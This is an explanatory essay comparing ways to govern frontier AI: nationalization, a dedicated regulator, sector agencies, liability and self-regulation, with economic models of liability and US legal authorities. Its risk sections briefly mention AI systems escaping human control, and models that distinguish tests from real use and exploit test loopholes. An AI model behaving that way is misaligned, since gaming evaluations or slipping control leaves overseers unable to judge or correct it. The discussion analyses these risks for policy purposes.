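# How Far Should Government Go in Regulating Advanced AI? State Control, a Dedicated Regulator, Sector Agencies, Liability and Self-Regulation Compared

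## What are the options, and how do they differ?

AI governance is the laws, institutions, standards and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the debate is about a small group of very capable systems and how much responsibility government should take for keeping them safe. Some people want the state to take control of the companies that build these systems. Others want a new regulator. Still others think existing agencies and courts can manage under current law, or would let the companies regulate themselves.

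### Frontier models and the companies that build them

An AI model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of data, whereas an ordinary program follows instructions that somebody wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped produce, calls AI "general-purpose" if it can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, making images or operating a computer. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same test, requiring capabilities "comparable to or slightly beyond the current cutting-edge."

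The definition of a frontier model changes every few months, which makes it awkward to write into law because companies need to know in advance whether a rule will cover their next model. The EU AI Act uses a threshold based on computing power, set at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. A fixed threshold like this still covers models long after they have stopped being among the most advanced. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), instead has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking could fall outside the order.

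Very few companies build these models. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists the five largest frontier developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said the frontier AI bill he introduced with colleagues in July 2026 focused on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

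Because there are only five leading companies, overseeing them looks easier than overseeing restaurants, but they don't control the whole field. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimated that the five probably had access to less than half of the world's AI computing power. They have serious competitors in China, and some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page put the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed ones. A rule that binds only the five leaders would therefore give governments roughly half a year before similar cyber abilities are available elsewhere, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

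### Three kinds of risk

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into three groups. The most familiar is misuse, where a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. Criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail and cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Biological and chemical weapons are the graver worry. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon.

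Malfunction covers harm that nobody intended. A model may invent a fact, write faulty code or give bad advice. The danger grows when it works as an agent, because it acts on its own and people have less chance to step in. The most extreme case is loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this, but their evidence stops in December 2025 and models have improved a great deal since.

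Finally, AI can affect society at large even when every model works as its developer intended. Widespread automation could cut employment and wages, though economists disagree about how much. Heavy reliance on AI may also weaken people's critical thinking. Bengio and colleagues call these effects "systemic risks". This causes some confusion because the EU AI Act uses the same phrase for large-scale harm from general-purpose models, which would include harm from a model that is misused or escapes control.

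The choice of regulatory model depends partly on the mix of risks. Someone who loses money to a faulty AI product can sue the company, but a worker whose occupation slowly disappears has no company to sue, and licences and safety tests would do little to help. Most proposals for regulating frontier AI models are about misuse and malfunction.

### The five models

State control is the most extensive option. On national security grounds, the government owns AI companies or directs what they build, when they release it and whom they serve. The essay *Soft Nationalization* distinguishes total nationalization, in which the state takes over both ownership and control, from a softer kind, in which officials use many separate policies to steer privately owned companies. It argues that the softer kind better describes where the US government is heading.

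In the "moderate" model, lawmakers create a dedicated public regulator to set and enforce rules for developers, which remain private. Its strongest tool is licensing, which forbids an activity until the regulator approves it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. A Brookings commentary from 2023, *The three challenges of AI regulation*, notes that the US government already licenses nuclear reactors, aircraft and broadcasters, and warns that licences tend to protect those who already hold them. A regulator can also require testing, audits or incident reports without issuing licences. The EU has taken this approach with its AI Office, which shares enforcement of the AI Act with other European and national authorities.

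Under the sector agencies model, existing regulators apply the laws they already have to AI in their own fields, without a new body. The medicines regulator handles AI in medicine, and the financial regulator handles AI in lending. Brookings quotes Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." The United Kingdom is the usual example of this model. Its government drew up general principles and asked existing regulators to apply them within their remits, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused US Approach to AI Governance*.

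Liability regulates AI through the courts. People harmed by AI sue for compensation, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care. Judges can apply old principles such as the duty of care, which obliges a company to look for the ill effects of its product and reduce them. Companies are aware of the legal risk. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" before selling shares to the public.

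Under self-regulation, companies write, apply and check their own rules, alone or through an industry body. It is the main form of soft law for AI. The scholars Gary Marchant and Braden Allenby define soft law as "a variety of nonbinding norms and techniques" (cited in Thierer, 2020). Governments write soft law too. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how each company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable.

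Sector agencies and liability are both usually called "light-touch" because neither requires a developer to get permission before training a model. But writers use the term so broadly that a politician who promises light-touch regulation has ruled out very little. Thierer applies it to the Clinton administration's 1997 internet policy, under which new digital services were "born free". The consultancy APCO Worldwide, in *Three Approaches to AI Governance*, applies it to Britain's sector regulators, and the National Taxpayers Union applies it to Japan's reliance on principles. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes Thierer's own position on AI as enforcement of existing law plus soft law, a category that covers everything outside the full and moderate models.

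### Five points of difference

This section compares what each model would do, using five questions: who decides, whether they act before or after harm, what legal authority they have, what sanctions they can impose, and what they target. Narayanan and colleagues compared five American proposals by asking why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. They left out timing because the proposals rarely discussed the order in which measures should come. We include timing and legal authority because both are too important to omit when comparing whole models.

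| Model | Who decides | Before or after harm | Legal authority | Sanction | Usual target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State control (full) | The president and national security officials | Before, and continuously | Defense and emergency powers, or a new statute | Direct orders; loss of contracts or of the company | The developer |
| Dedicated regulator (moderate) | A new public body | Mostly before, with penalties after | A new statute | Fines, a blocked release, a withdrawn licence | The developer or the model |
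| Sector agencies (light-touch) | Existing regulators | Depends on the field: before sale for medicines, mostly after for consumer fraud | Statutes already in force | Fines, recalls, refused approvals | The use |
| Liability (light-touch) | Judges and juries, once somebody sues | After | Common law and existing statutes | Compensation | Whoever the court holds responsible, developer or user |
| Self-regulation (soft law) | Companies and industry bodies | Mostly before | None needed | Bad publicity, lost customers | The developer's own conduct and models |

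Government can act before harm occurs (ex ante), as with a licence, or after it (ex post), as with a lawsuit, although a company that fears a lawsuit may well change its behavior beforehand. Bengio and colleagues describe the choice as an "evidence dilemma" because officials who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait for proof may leave people exposed. Ex ante rules also rely heavily on testing, which can miss dangerous abilities because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

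How soon each option could start depends on whether it needs new legal authority. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, divides policy proposals into those that use existing laws and institutions and those that need new ones. Agencies, courts and companies can act immediately. A dedicated regulator needs Congress to act first, which is probably a large part of why the United States doesn't have one.

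Official documents are most likely to mislead readers about sanctions. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares policy in seven countries and the EU, and warns against treating policy instruments as interchangeable. Voluntary guidance can describe a safety practice in more detail than a binding law and still carry no penalty for a company that ignores it. A statute can also lack penalties. Japan's 2025 AI law is close to soft law in this respect, because officials work through guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for private firms.

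Rules can target uses, models or developers, and this choice is the most technical of the five points and one of the most disputed. Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. A rule about uses would apply to the hospital. A rule about models would require tests of the chatbot's model, wherever people use it. A rule about developers would cover the security and internal controls of the company that built the model, and perhaps its unreleased models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report that supporters of use-based rules want developers to be free to experiment without licences and numerous technical standards. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves argue for frontier statutes that cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. The main reason not to regulate only uses, given in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's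 *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024), is that nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a general-purpose model.

Actual proposals often combine options from the table. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests that government authorize private bodies to certify developers who volunteer, and that certified developers get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. The proposal combines elements of a regulator and self-regulation, and reduces liability in exchange.

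### Why "more" and "less" government is not one scale

The models differ in at least two ways: how much power the state has over a company, and how strict the safety rules are. A single scale from most government to least is fine as a first sketch, but it merges the two. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center places countries on a similar scale, with a laissez-faire United States at one end, Chinese command-and-control at the other, and the EU between them, where regulators and companies work out rules in dialogue.

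Greater state control does not always bring stricter safety rules. A government might take over a developer because it wants better weapons sooner than a rival. State power would then be close to its maximum, yet the officials in charge may see outside testing as a delay and skip it. People harmed by the system might also find it harder to get compensation, since American law lets them sue the federal government only where it has consented to be sued. By contrast, private companies own most American commercial nuclear reactors, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every one under some of the most demanding safety rules in any industry.

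Liability also doesn't fit on a scale from light to heavy regulation. It is called light because it requires no new agency or permission, but a single large verdict could cost a developer more than any fine a regulator would impose.

The Trump administration is hard to place on this spectrum. The president opposes AI legislation, which puts him near the laissez-faire end. But one bill now in Congress would require government approval before an advanced model's release, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would in effect formalize what the administration already does. If they are right, the federal government already exercises a lot of control over AI with few formal rules.

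### Where the United States stands in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without consensus. Newer and stronger bills are still proposals.

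The United States has pieces of several models instead of a statute. Executive Order 14409 lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and it expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. In September, the five big developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding", though Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies are due to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

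Federal agencies still apply their existing powers in their own fields. OpenAI faces a class action over a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the plaintiffs argue that the incident's autonomous nature is no defense. California has a frontier AI law, and other states have passed narrower laws on chatbots and automated decisions. The federal government has begun to oppose state AI laws. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by xAI, now part of SpaceX, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

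## By what standards can the models be compared?

Each of the five models has strengths and weaknesses. Lawsuits, for example, cost very little until somebody gets hurt, but they don't help victims if the company has run out of money. Economists have studied such trade-offs for decades, mostly in cars, factories and medicines, and much of their work applies to AI.

### Liability or regulation?

Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared two ways to control a dangerous activity. The law can make people pay for the harm they cause, or it can tell them in advance how to behave. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four things that determine which works better:

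- whether the government or the people creating the risk know more about it
- whether those people could pay for all the harm they might do
- whether they might escape a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to run

His 1984 article in the *Journal of Legal Studies* concludes that the law broadly gets the choice right. Courts handle ordinary accidents, while regulators restrict activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment.

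Liability applies only after the damage is done, but it can still lead companies to take care beforehand. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains why with a formula. The cost of a risky activity to society is *x + p(x)h*, where *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident given that spending, and *h* is the harm. If a company must pay *h* after every accident it causes, its own expected costs are also *x + p(x)h*. It will then choose the level of care that is best for society, without the government having to work out what that level is.

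Developers usually know more than regulators about their systems, which favors liability. They have the model, the training data and the internal test results, and they know what each safeguard would cost. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) even says that regulators cannot verify companies' safety claims. But AI developers have less of an advantage than most manufacturers because, as Winter and Bullock point out, an AI system may have capabilities that its creators don't know about at first. Governments also know some things that companies don't, such as classified intelligence about who is trying to build a biological weapon.

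The advantage also depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, so a court only has to measure the harm. Under negligence, the more common rule, the company pays only if it took too little care. The court then has to decide how much care was enough, and a judge is no better able to do that for a frontier model than a regulator is.

The chance that whoever caused a harm will never be sued is a bigger worry with AI than with cars. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives two reasons why victims may not sue: the harm may be hard to trace to its source, or it may be spread thinly over many people. A hospital that loses its records in a cyberattack may never learn which model was used to write the malicious code. If a scam takes $50 from each of a million people, none of them has much reason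 to hire a lawyer.

Even victims who do sue can fail to prove who was responsible. Courts have traditionally required a more than 50% chance that the defendant caused the harm. If four developers' models are equally likely to have written the code, each has a 25% chance of being the source, so none of the developers pays. Some courts have instead divided the damages according to each defendant's likelihood of having caused the harm, but they need good evidence of those likelihoods.

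Liability is cheaper to run than a regulator when accidents are rare, because courts spend money only after harm occurs, while a regulator needs staff every year. But frontier AI could cause so much harm that the cost of running an agency hardly matters. A regulator with a budget of $500 million a year would cover that budget if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion accident by 0.05 percentage points. Complying with the regulator's rules could cost far more than running it.

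### When a company can't pay

Accidents caused by frontier AI differ from ordinary accidents most in the responsible company's ability to pay. Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if it could cause more harm than it can pay for. Such a company has too little reason to be careful, because once the harm exceeds what it can pay, a worse accident costs it nothing extra.

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a model causes a $1 trillion accident, so the expected harm is $10 billion. A precaution that costs $2 billion and halves the chance would reduce expected harm by $5 billion, leaving society $3 billion better off.

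Now suppose the developer has $100 billion in assets. It can't lose more than that, so its own expected liability is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. The precaution would reduce this to $0.5 billion. The developer would have to spend $2 billion to save $0.5 billion, so it doesn't take the precaution.

The company would need at least $400 billion to lose before the precaution made financial sense, even if victims were certain to sue and win. If the chance of that were only 50%, it would need $800 billion.

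Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether AI developers could survive a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Trout, who works for a firm that underwrites AI risks, concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. The judgment would probably have bankrupted the smaller startups, and Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic.

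Those judgments used finances from mid-2025, which have since changed greatly. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic now has $131 billion on hand. The company could pay $20 billion without much trouble, but a $1 trillion accident would still far exceed its means. It has also committed to buy about $800 billion of computing power, so victims might have to compete with suppliers for whatever money was left.

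The example probably understates the largest companies' incentive to take precautions. Shareholders lose the whole value of their stock if their company goes bankrupt, and Trout put the market values of the four giants in the low trillions. On these numbers, Alphabet would have enough to lose that it would pay for the precaution, as long as it expected victims to win in court.

Some companies may also care about harm they would never pay for. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. It's hard to know how much difference this makes when billions of dollars are at stake. Trout also describes pressures in the opposite direction, including a race for market share, overconfident founders, and rivals' ability to benefit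 from a company's safety research without paying for it.

A regulator can get around the problem by ordering the $2 billion precaution as a condition of doing business. The company's decision then no longer depends on the size of its assets. But the regulator might order the wrong precaution. Suppose it demands one that costs $9 billion and has the same effect. Society then spends $9 billion to avoid $5 billion of expected harm and ends up $4 billion worse off than if the regulator had done nothing.

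So a regulator adds $3 billion if it chooses the right precaution and loses $4 billion if it chooses the wrong one. If those are the only two possibilities, it has to be right more than four times in seven, or about 57% of the time, to be worth having. That isn't a very high standard, but an agency with little technical staff could fail to meet it.

Shavell also assumes that the regulator can't tell companies apart, so it sets one standard to suit the average. Safer companies then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones spend too little. This flaw would be serious with thousands of factories, but it is probably smaller with five leading developers, since a regulator could study each of them.

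The same model shows why a government might want both liability and regulation. If companies face lawsuits as well as a safety standard, the riskier ones will do more than the standard requires to avoid paying damages. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need without liability. If companies have too little at stake, however, none of them will exceed the standard, and liability adds nothing.

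For AI, this suggests that the answer depends on the harm. Liability looks well suited to a chatbot that gives a customer bad financial advice, because the harm is modest, the customer knows whom to sue and the developer can pay. If somebody started a pandemic with a model's help, the developer couldn't pay for the damage and the source might be impossible to prove. *Catastrophic Liability* broadly favors using liability, but accepts that lawsuits can't prevent all harms and that other regulation has to address the rest.

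### What the economics leaves out

Shavell's comparison covers only two options, but self-regulation is easy to add. Customers who can see that a product is risky will pay less for it, which gives the company some reason to make it safer without a lawsuit or official order. However, the victims of a pandemic may never have been customers, and their losses don't reduce the company's sales in the same way.

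State control is harder to fit into Shavell's framework, which assumes that the regulator sometimes lacks information but always wants what is best for society. The framework also assumes that there is only one country and that the technology doesn't change while people decide what to do. Dropping these assumptions adds six standards.

The most obvious standard is speed. New technology tends to develop faster than laws, regulations and courts can adapt, which scholars call the "pacing problem". Winter and Bullock argue that people are especially bad at keeping up when progress is exponential. The International Energy Agency, for instance, kept predicting that growth in solar power would level off while the industry went on growing by about 25% a year.

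Anyone who expects AI to keep improving quickly has good reason to treat speed as the most important standard, since a well-designed rule may be useless if it arrives after the AI systems it was written for have been replaced. Governments also need years to hire experts and set up secure testing, so they can't wait until the danger is obvious to start. Self-regulation is the fastest model, because companies can change their own rules overnight.

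However, rules made quickly are often bad. Congress tried to get ahead of home taping with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, but the personal computer made most of the law obsolete almost immediately. *Rules for Robots*, a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls this "Ready! Fire! Aim!", a phrase it borrows from a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency.

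Regulators need expertise to choose correctly between the $2 billion precaution and the $9 billion one. Broad legal powers don't help an official who can't tell which safeguards work, and they make that official's mistakes bigger. A judge in a negligence case or a general in charge of a nationalized lab needs expertise too. Most of it is now inside the companies, which is the best argument for letting them regulate themselves.

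It is also one reason to worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favor the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler made the classic case in 1971, arguing that industries often want regulation and get it run for their own benefit. A few companies with billions at stake will lobby on every detail of a rule, while members of the public each have too little at stake to bother.

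Companies can capture the agency that regulates them without bribery, because it may depend on them for information and its staff may hope to work for them one day. The risk is high in frontier AI, which has a handful of rich companies and a severe shortage of independent experts. A captured regulator can be worse than none, because it keeps new competitors out and falsely reassures the public that the companies are being supervised.

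The harm done by slowing innovation is easy to underrate because the victims are invisible. If a rule delays a medicine that AI would have helped to discover, the patients who die in the meantime never find out and can't sue anyone. Winter and Bullock say, for example, that air pollution has likely killed hundreds of thousands of people who would have lived longer if regulation hadn't made nuclear energy so expensive. People who think AI will bring similar benefits should demand a strong justification for any rule that slows it down.

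State control looks worst when judged by the risk that concentrated power will be abused. Voters can usually remove a government that regulates badly, and courts can strike down its rules. But a government with sole control of the most capable AI systems might use them to watch its opponents and stay in office, and then nobody could correct its other mistakes. For someone who takes this possibility seriously, it could outweigh all the other standards.

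If AI is left to private companies, a small group of people will still have a great deal of power over a very capable technology. Anthropic is an unusual example. It says that after its stock offering, a company organized by its seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. A separate trust will generally choose the majority of the board.

Finally, AI risks cross borders, but most laws apply only within one country. A pathogen designed with a Chinese open-weight model would kill Americans as easily as one designed with an American model. Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions in democracies would lower the long-term chance of catastrophe, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian countries. This is a reason to favor regulatory models that other governments might copy or join, but a weaker reason to do nothing at home, because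 the leading American developers are still ahead and a domestic rule would reach the most capable systems first.

### Two kinds of error

Anyone who decides whether to release an AI model can mistakenly block a safe one or allow a dangerous one. Better tests reduce both errors. With a given test, a stricter pass mark catches more dangerous models but also blocks more safe ones.

The balance between catching dangerous models and wrongly blocking safe ones depends heavily on how many models are dangerous. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. If one model in 1,000 is dangerous, the test will probably catch it but will also block about 50 safe models. If 50 in 1,000 are dangerous, it will catch about 45 of them and block about 48 safe ones. The test is equally accurate in both cases, but it looks much more worthwhile in the second because it blocks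 only about one safe model for each dangerous one it catches.

The people who decide don't weigh the two errors equally either. The public will blame a regulator for approving an AI system that causes a disaster, but few people will notice if it delays a useful one, so regulators have a reason to be too strict. A developer earns money from releasing a system and may bear only part of the harm, so it has a reason to be too lax.

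People who agree about everything else can therefore favor different governance models because they disagree about the chance of catastrophe. The table uses the precautions from the earlier example, each of which halves the chance of a $1 trillion accident, and varies only how likely the accident is without them.

| Yearly chance of the accident | Expected harm avoided | Net result of the $2 billion precaution | Net result of the $9 billion precaution |
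|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.5 billion | −$1.5 billion | −$8.5 billion |
| 1% | $5 billion | +$3 billion | −$4 billion |
| 5% | $25 billion | +$23 billion | +$16 billion |

Someone who believes the probability in the top row will see both precautions as a waste of money and prefer to leave matters to companies and courts. At 1%, the answer depends on whether the regulator is competent. At 5%, even a clumsy regulator that orders the overpriced precaution does far better than a company that takes none. Someone who thinks the chance is even higher might accept state control, despite the danger of abuse.

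In the bottom row, the pessimist's case for a regulator partly depends on companies being less worried than the pessimist is, or on victims being unlikely to win in court. A company with $100 billion in assets that also put the chance at 5% would expect the cheaper precaution to save it $2.5 billion in liability, so it would spend the $2 billion without being told to.

Winter and Bullock observe that support for leaving AI to the market usually depends on doubts about how capable AI will become. This seems right, but it doesn't explain every disagreement. They think there is a real possibility of AI as significant as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, yet they oppose strict rules now because they don't trust governments to predict what the rules should say.

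Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe on this scale from past accidents, because none has happened, so people argue instead about who has to prove what. The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants regulators to show that a substantial problem exists before they act. Applied strictly, this would rule out most measures against a catastrophe until after the first one. The most extreme version of the precautionary principle instead requires developers to prove that a new technology is safe. Winter and Bullock reject that version because it would block transformative AI for the foreseeable future, including systems that might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war.

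## What would full state control of AI companies involve?

State control appeals to people who fear an AI catastrophe, but also to those who worry that a rival country could turn advanced AI into a decisive weapon and those who want the public to share in the profits. The word "nationalization" covers several different arrangements, from seizing the companies to taking a small stake in them.

### Four forms of control

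Under outright nationalization, the government owns the companies, appoints their managers and employs their researchers. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that a few oligarchs shouldn't hold what he considers a weapon of mass destruction. He cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He adds that outsiders can't tell whether the companies are building something that deadly or committing fraud. Many readers took the column as a call for a bailout, so he wrote a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), to insist that the owners should get nothing.

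In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose that the government take over the two companies only if investors give up on them. That would presumably be much cheaper than buying them at the height of a boom.

A single government-led project would pool the leading companies' researchers and computers under public direction, perhaps without changing who owns them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) sets out a detailed plan. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists about how the United States could build superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more capable than people at every task, before China does. They concluded that the Department of Energy would probably have to oversee the work, but most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted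 that officials could run it day to day. The government would therefore supervise the project and its security, while the companies did the technical work.

Harris and Harris put the big cloud companies' infrastructure spending at $300 billion for 2025, equal to almost 20% of the federal discretionary budget. They would therefore let private investors keep paying for more capable models in return for profits from any that the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, which investors have less reason to fund.

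With an equity stake, the government becomes a shareholder and leaves the company's managers and staff in place. Its control depends on the size of the stake and the votes attached. OpenAI has reportedly proposed giving the government 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). Sen. Bernie Sanders wants the public to own 50% of the largest AI companies. His bill, described in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, would have a seven-member commission vote the public's shares.

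Under soft nationalization, AI companies stay privately owned. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes it as a series of stages. Officials first use reports and tests to see what companies are doing. They then require permission for some training runs or releases. After that, they bring the companies into classified military and intelligence work, with priority access to chips and power. Seizure becomes a serious option only if these steps fail or a crisis hits. Soft nationalization would make the AI industry resemble the defense industry, where private companies depend on public contracts and the government takes priority in an emergency.

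| Form | Who owns the companies | Who directs the work | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright nationalization | The government | Officials, or managers they appoint | Public employees |
| Single project | Probably private investors, with public funding for some functions | A department supervises; companies manage daily work | Company researchers and vetted contractors |
| Equity stake | Private shareholders and the government | Company managers, subject to the government's votes | Company employees |
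| Soft nationalization | Private shareholders | Company managers, within limits that officials set | Company employees, some with security clearances |

### What the law allows

No existing statute clearly lets a president take over an AI company, so officials would have to combine narrower powers to gain control. The legal think tank LawAI surveys these powers in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, which it wrote while President Biden's 2023 AI order was still in force.

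Among existing US laws, the Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the government the most power over AI companies. One section lets the government demand information from companies, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it to make developers report the results of their safety tests. Another lets officials require a company to fill government orders before others. The company must accept these orders but is paid for them, as makers of masks and ventilators were during the Covid pandemic.

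On its face, the act also lets the president "allocate" materials, services and facilities. In theory, officials could reserve scarce chips for developers that met safety conditions, or order other developers to put different work ahead of a dangerous model. LawAI considers this unlikely because no administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War.

The Defense Production Act doesn't typically let the government take over companies or dictate every detail of a product's design, according to Business Today (2026). An order to deliver an existing model sooner resembles the ventilator orders, but an order to build a version without its safeguards is much harder to justify as prioritization. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, concludes that what the act lets the government require depends on exactly what it demands, and that the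 act's ambiguities help both sides. He was writing the day after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic.

Ackerman wants to use the act to confiscate AI companies, but the provision that came closest to allowing this has lapsed. It let the president requisition property, but the government had to pay for it. The act also needs periodic renewal. The 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025, so a lasting system of control would need Congress to keep renewing the act.

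Emergency economic powers apply mainly to transactions with a foreign party. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can investigate, regulate or block transactions involving a foreign country or national after declaring an emergency that arises wholly or substantially abroad. The government could stop an American developer from selling subscriptions overseas until its model had passed a safety test, but it couldn't use the act to control a purely domestic sale. The act also exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether courts would apply that exemption to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

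The Communications Act of 1934 also gives the president an emergency power to close or take control of certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, a category that could arguably include most data centers. This is the closest current law comes to a power to seize AI infrastructure. But LawAI reports that no president has ever used it, and courts might not accept that it covers AI.

Export controls let the government block a sale but not force a company to build anything. The Commerce Department requires a license to export any of more than 3,000 listed items, and "export" includes showing a listed item to a foreign national inside the United States. Officials can therefore influence who works on a model as well as who buys it. They can also act quickly, as in August 2022, when the department sent Nvidia a letter that immediately restricted some of its chip sales to China and Russia.

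The export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can download, which is their main gap. If officials tried to stop a developer from publishing an open-weight model, they would face a First Amendment challenge. Courts in the 1990s struck down export rules against publishing encryption software. Weights may be easier to restrict than source code because people can't read them.

Classification works best when a company already does government work, because officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. That usually excludes a company's own research. A classified contract brings the work done under it into the classification system, and the staff who do that work then need security clearances. The government can keep people off a project by refusing them clearances, but it can't force anyone to apply for one or to stay in the job. Harris and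 Harris think the official clearance process is far too slow for an AI project and suggest private background checks instead.

The remaining option is to take the companies and pay for them. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation", normally market value, when it takes private property for public use. The president also needs authority from Congress or the Constitution. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him give them back. Sanders's office values half the stock of the largest AI companies at $7 trillion, so buying all the stock would cost about $14 trillion, roughly twice what the federal government spends in a year.

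Sanders would avoid that cost by calling the transfer a one-time tax, payable in stock. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the label makes no difference and that the plan would probably violate the Fifth Amendment. The Supreme Court has said that taxes are not takings, which helps Sanders. But a levy that takes half the shares of a few companies would severely test that principle, and the outcome is uncertain.

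### The case for control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of state control in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that officials would come to see AI as the most important national security challenge since the atomic bomb. A shock, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure, would then push Washington to act as suddenly as it did over Covid in March 2020. The leading companies would merge more or less "voluntarily", Congress would spend trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the companies might end up working with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

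Aschenbrenner expected the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, so it's too early to say he was wrong. As of December 2026, there has been no merger and there is no secure site. The federal government has become much more involved with the companies, but so far this looks more like soft nationalization than the project he described.

Some people in the industry also take the idea seriously. Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, said he had been telling other executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized", according to Fortune (2026). Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that Sam Altman has said it might be better if building artificial general intelligence (AGI) were a government project.

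Much of Aschenbrenner's argument is about security. A spy who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it, and Aschenbrenner doubts that a private company could withstand an all-out Chinese effort to steal its weights. Harris and Harris believe that China has almost certainly penetrated all the American frontier labs already. They also describe a $20,000 attack that could disable a multi-billion-dollar facility for six months. Much of their evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and they redacted parts of their report, so outsiders can't check how bad the problem is.

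Even if they are right, the government could improve security without taking over the companies. Harris and Harris want the government to secure the labs whether or not it starts a national project. It could lend companies its experts or require good security by law.

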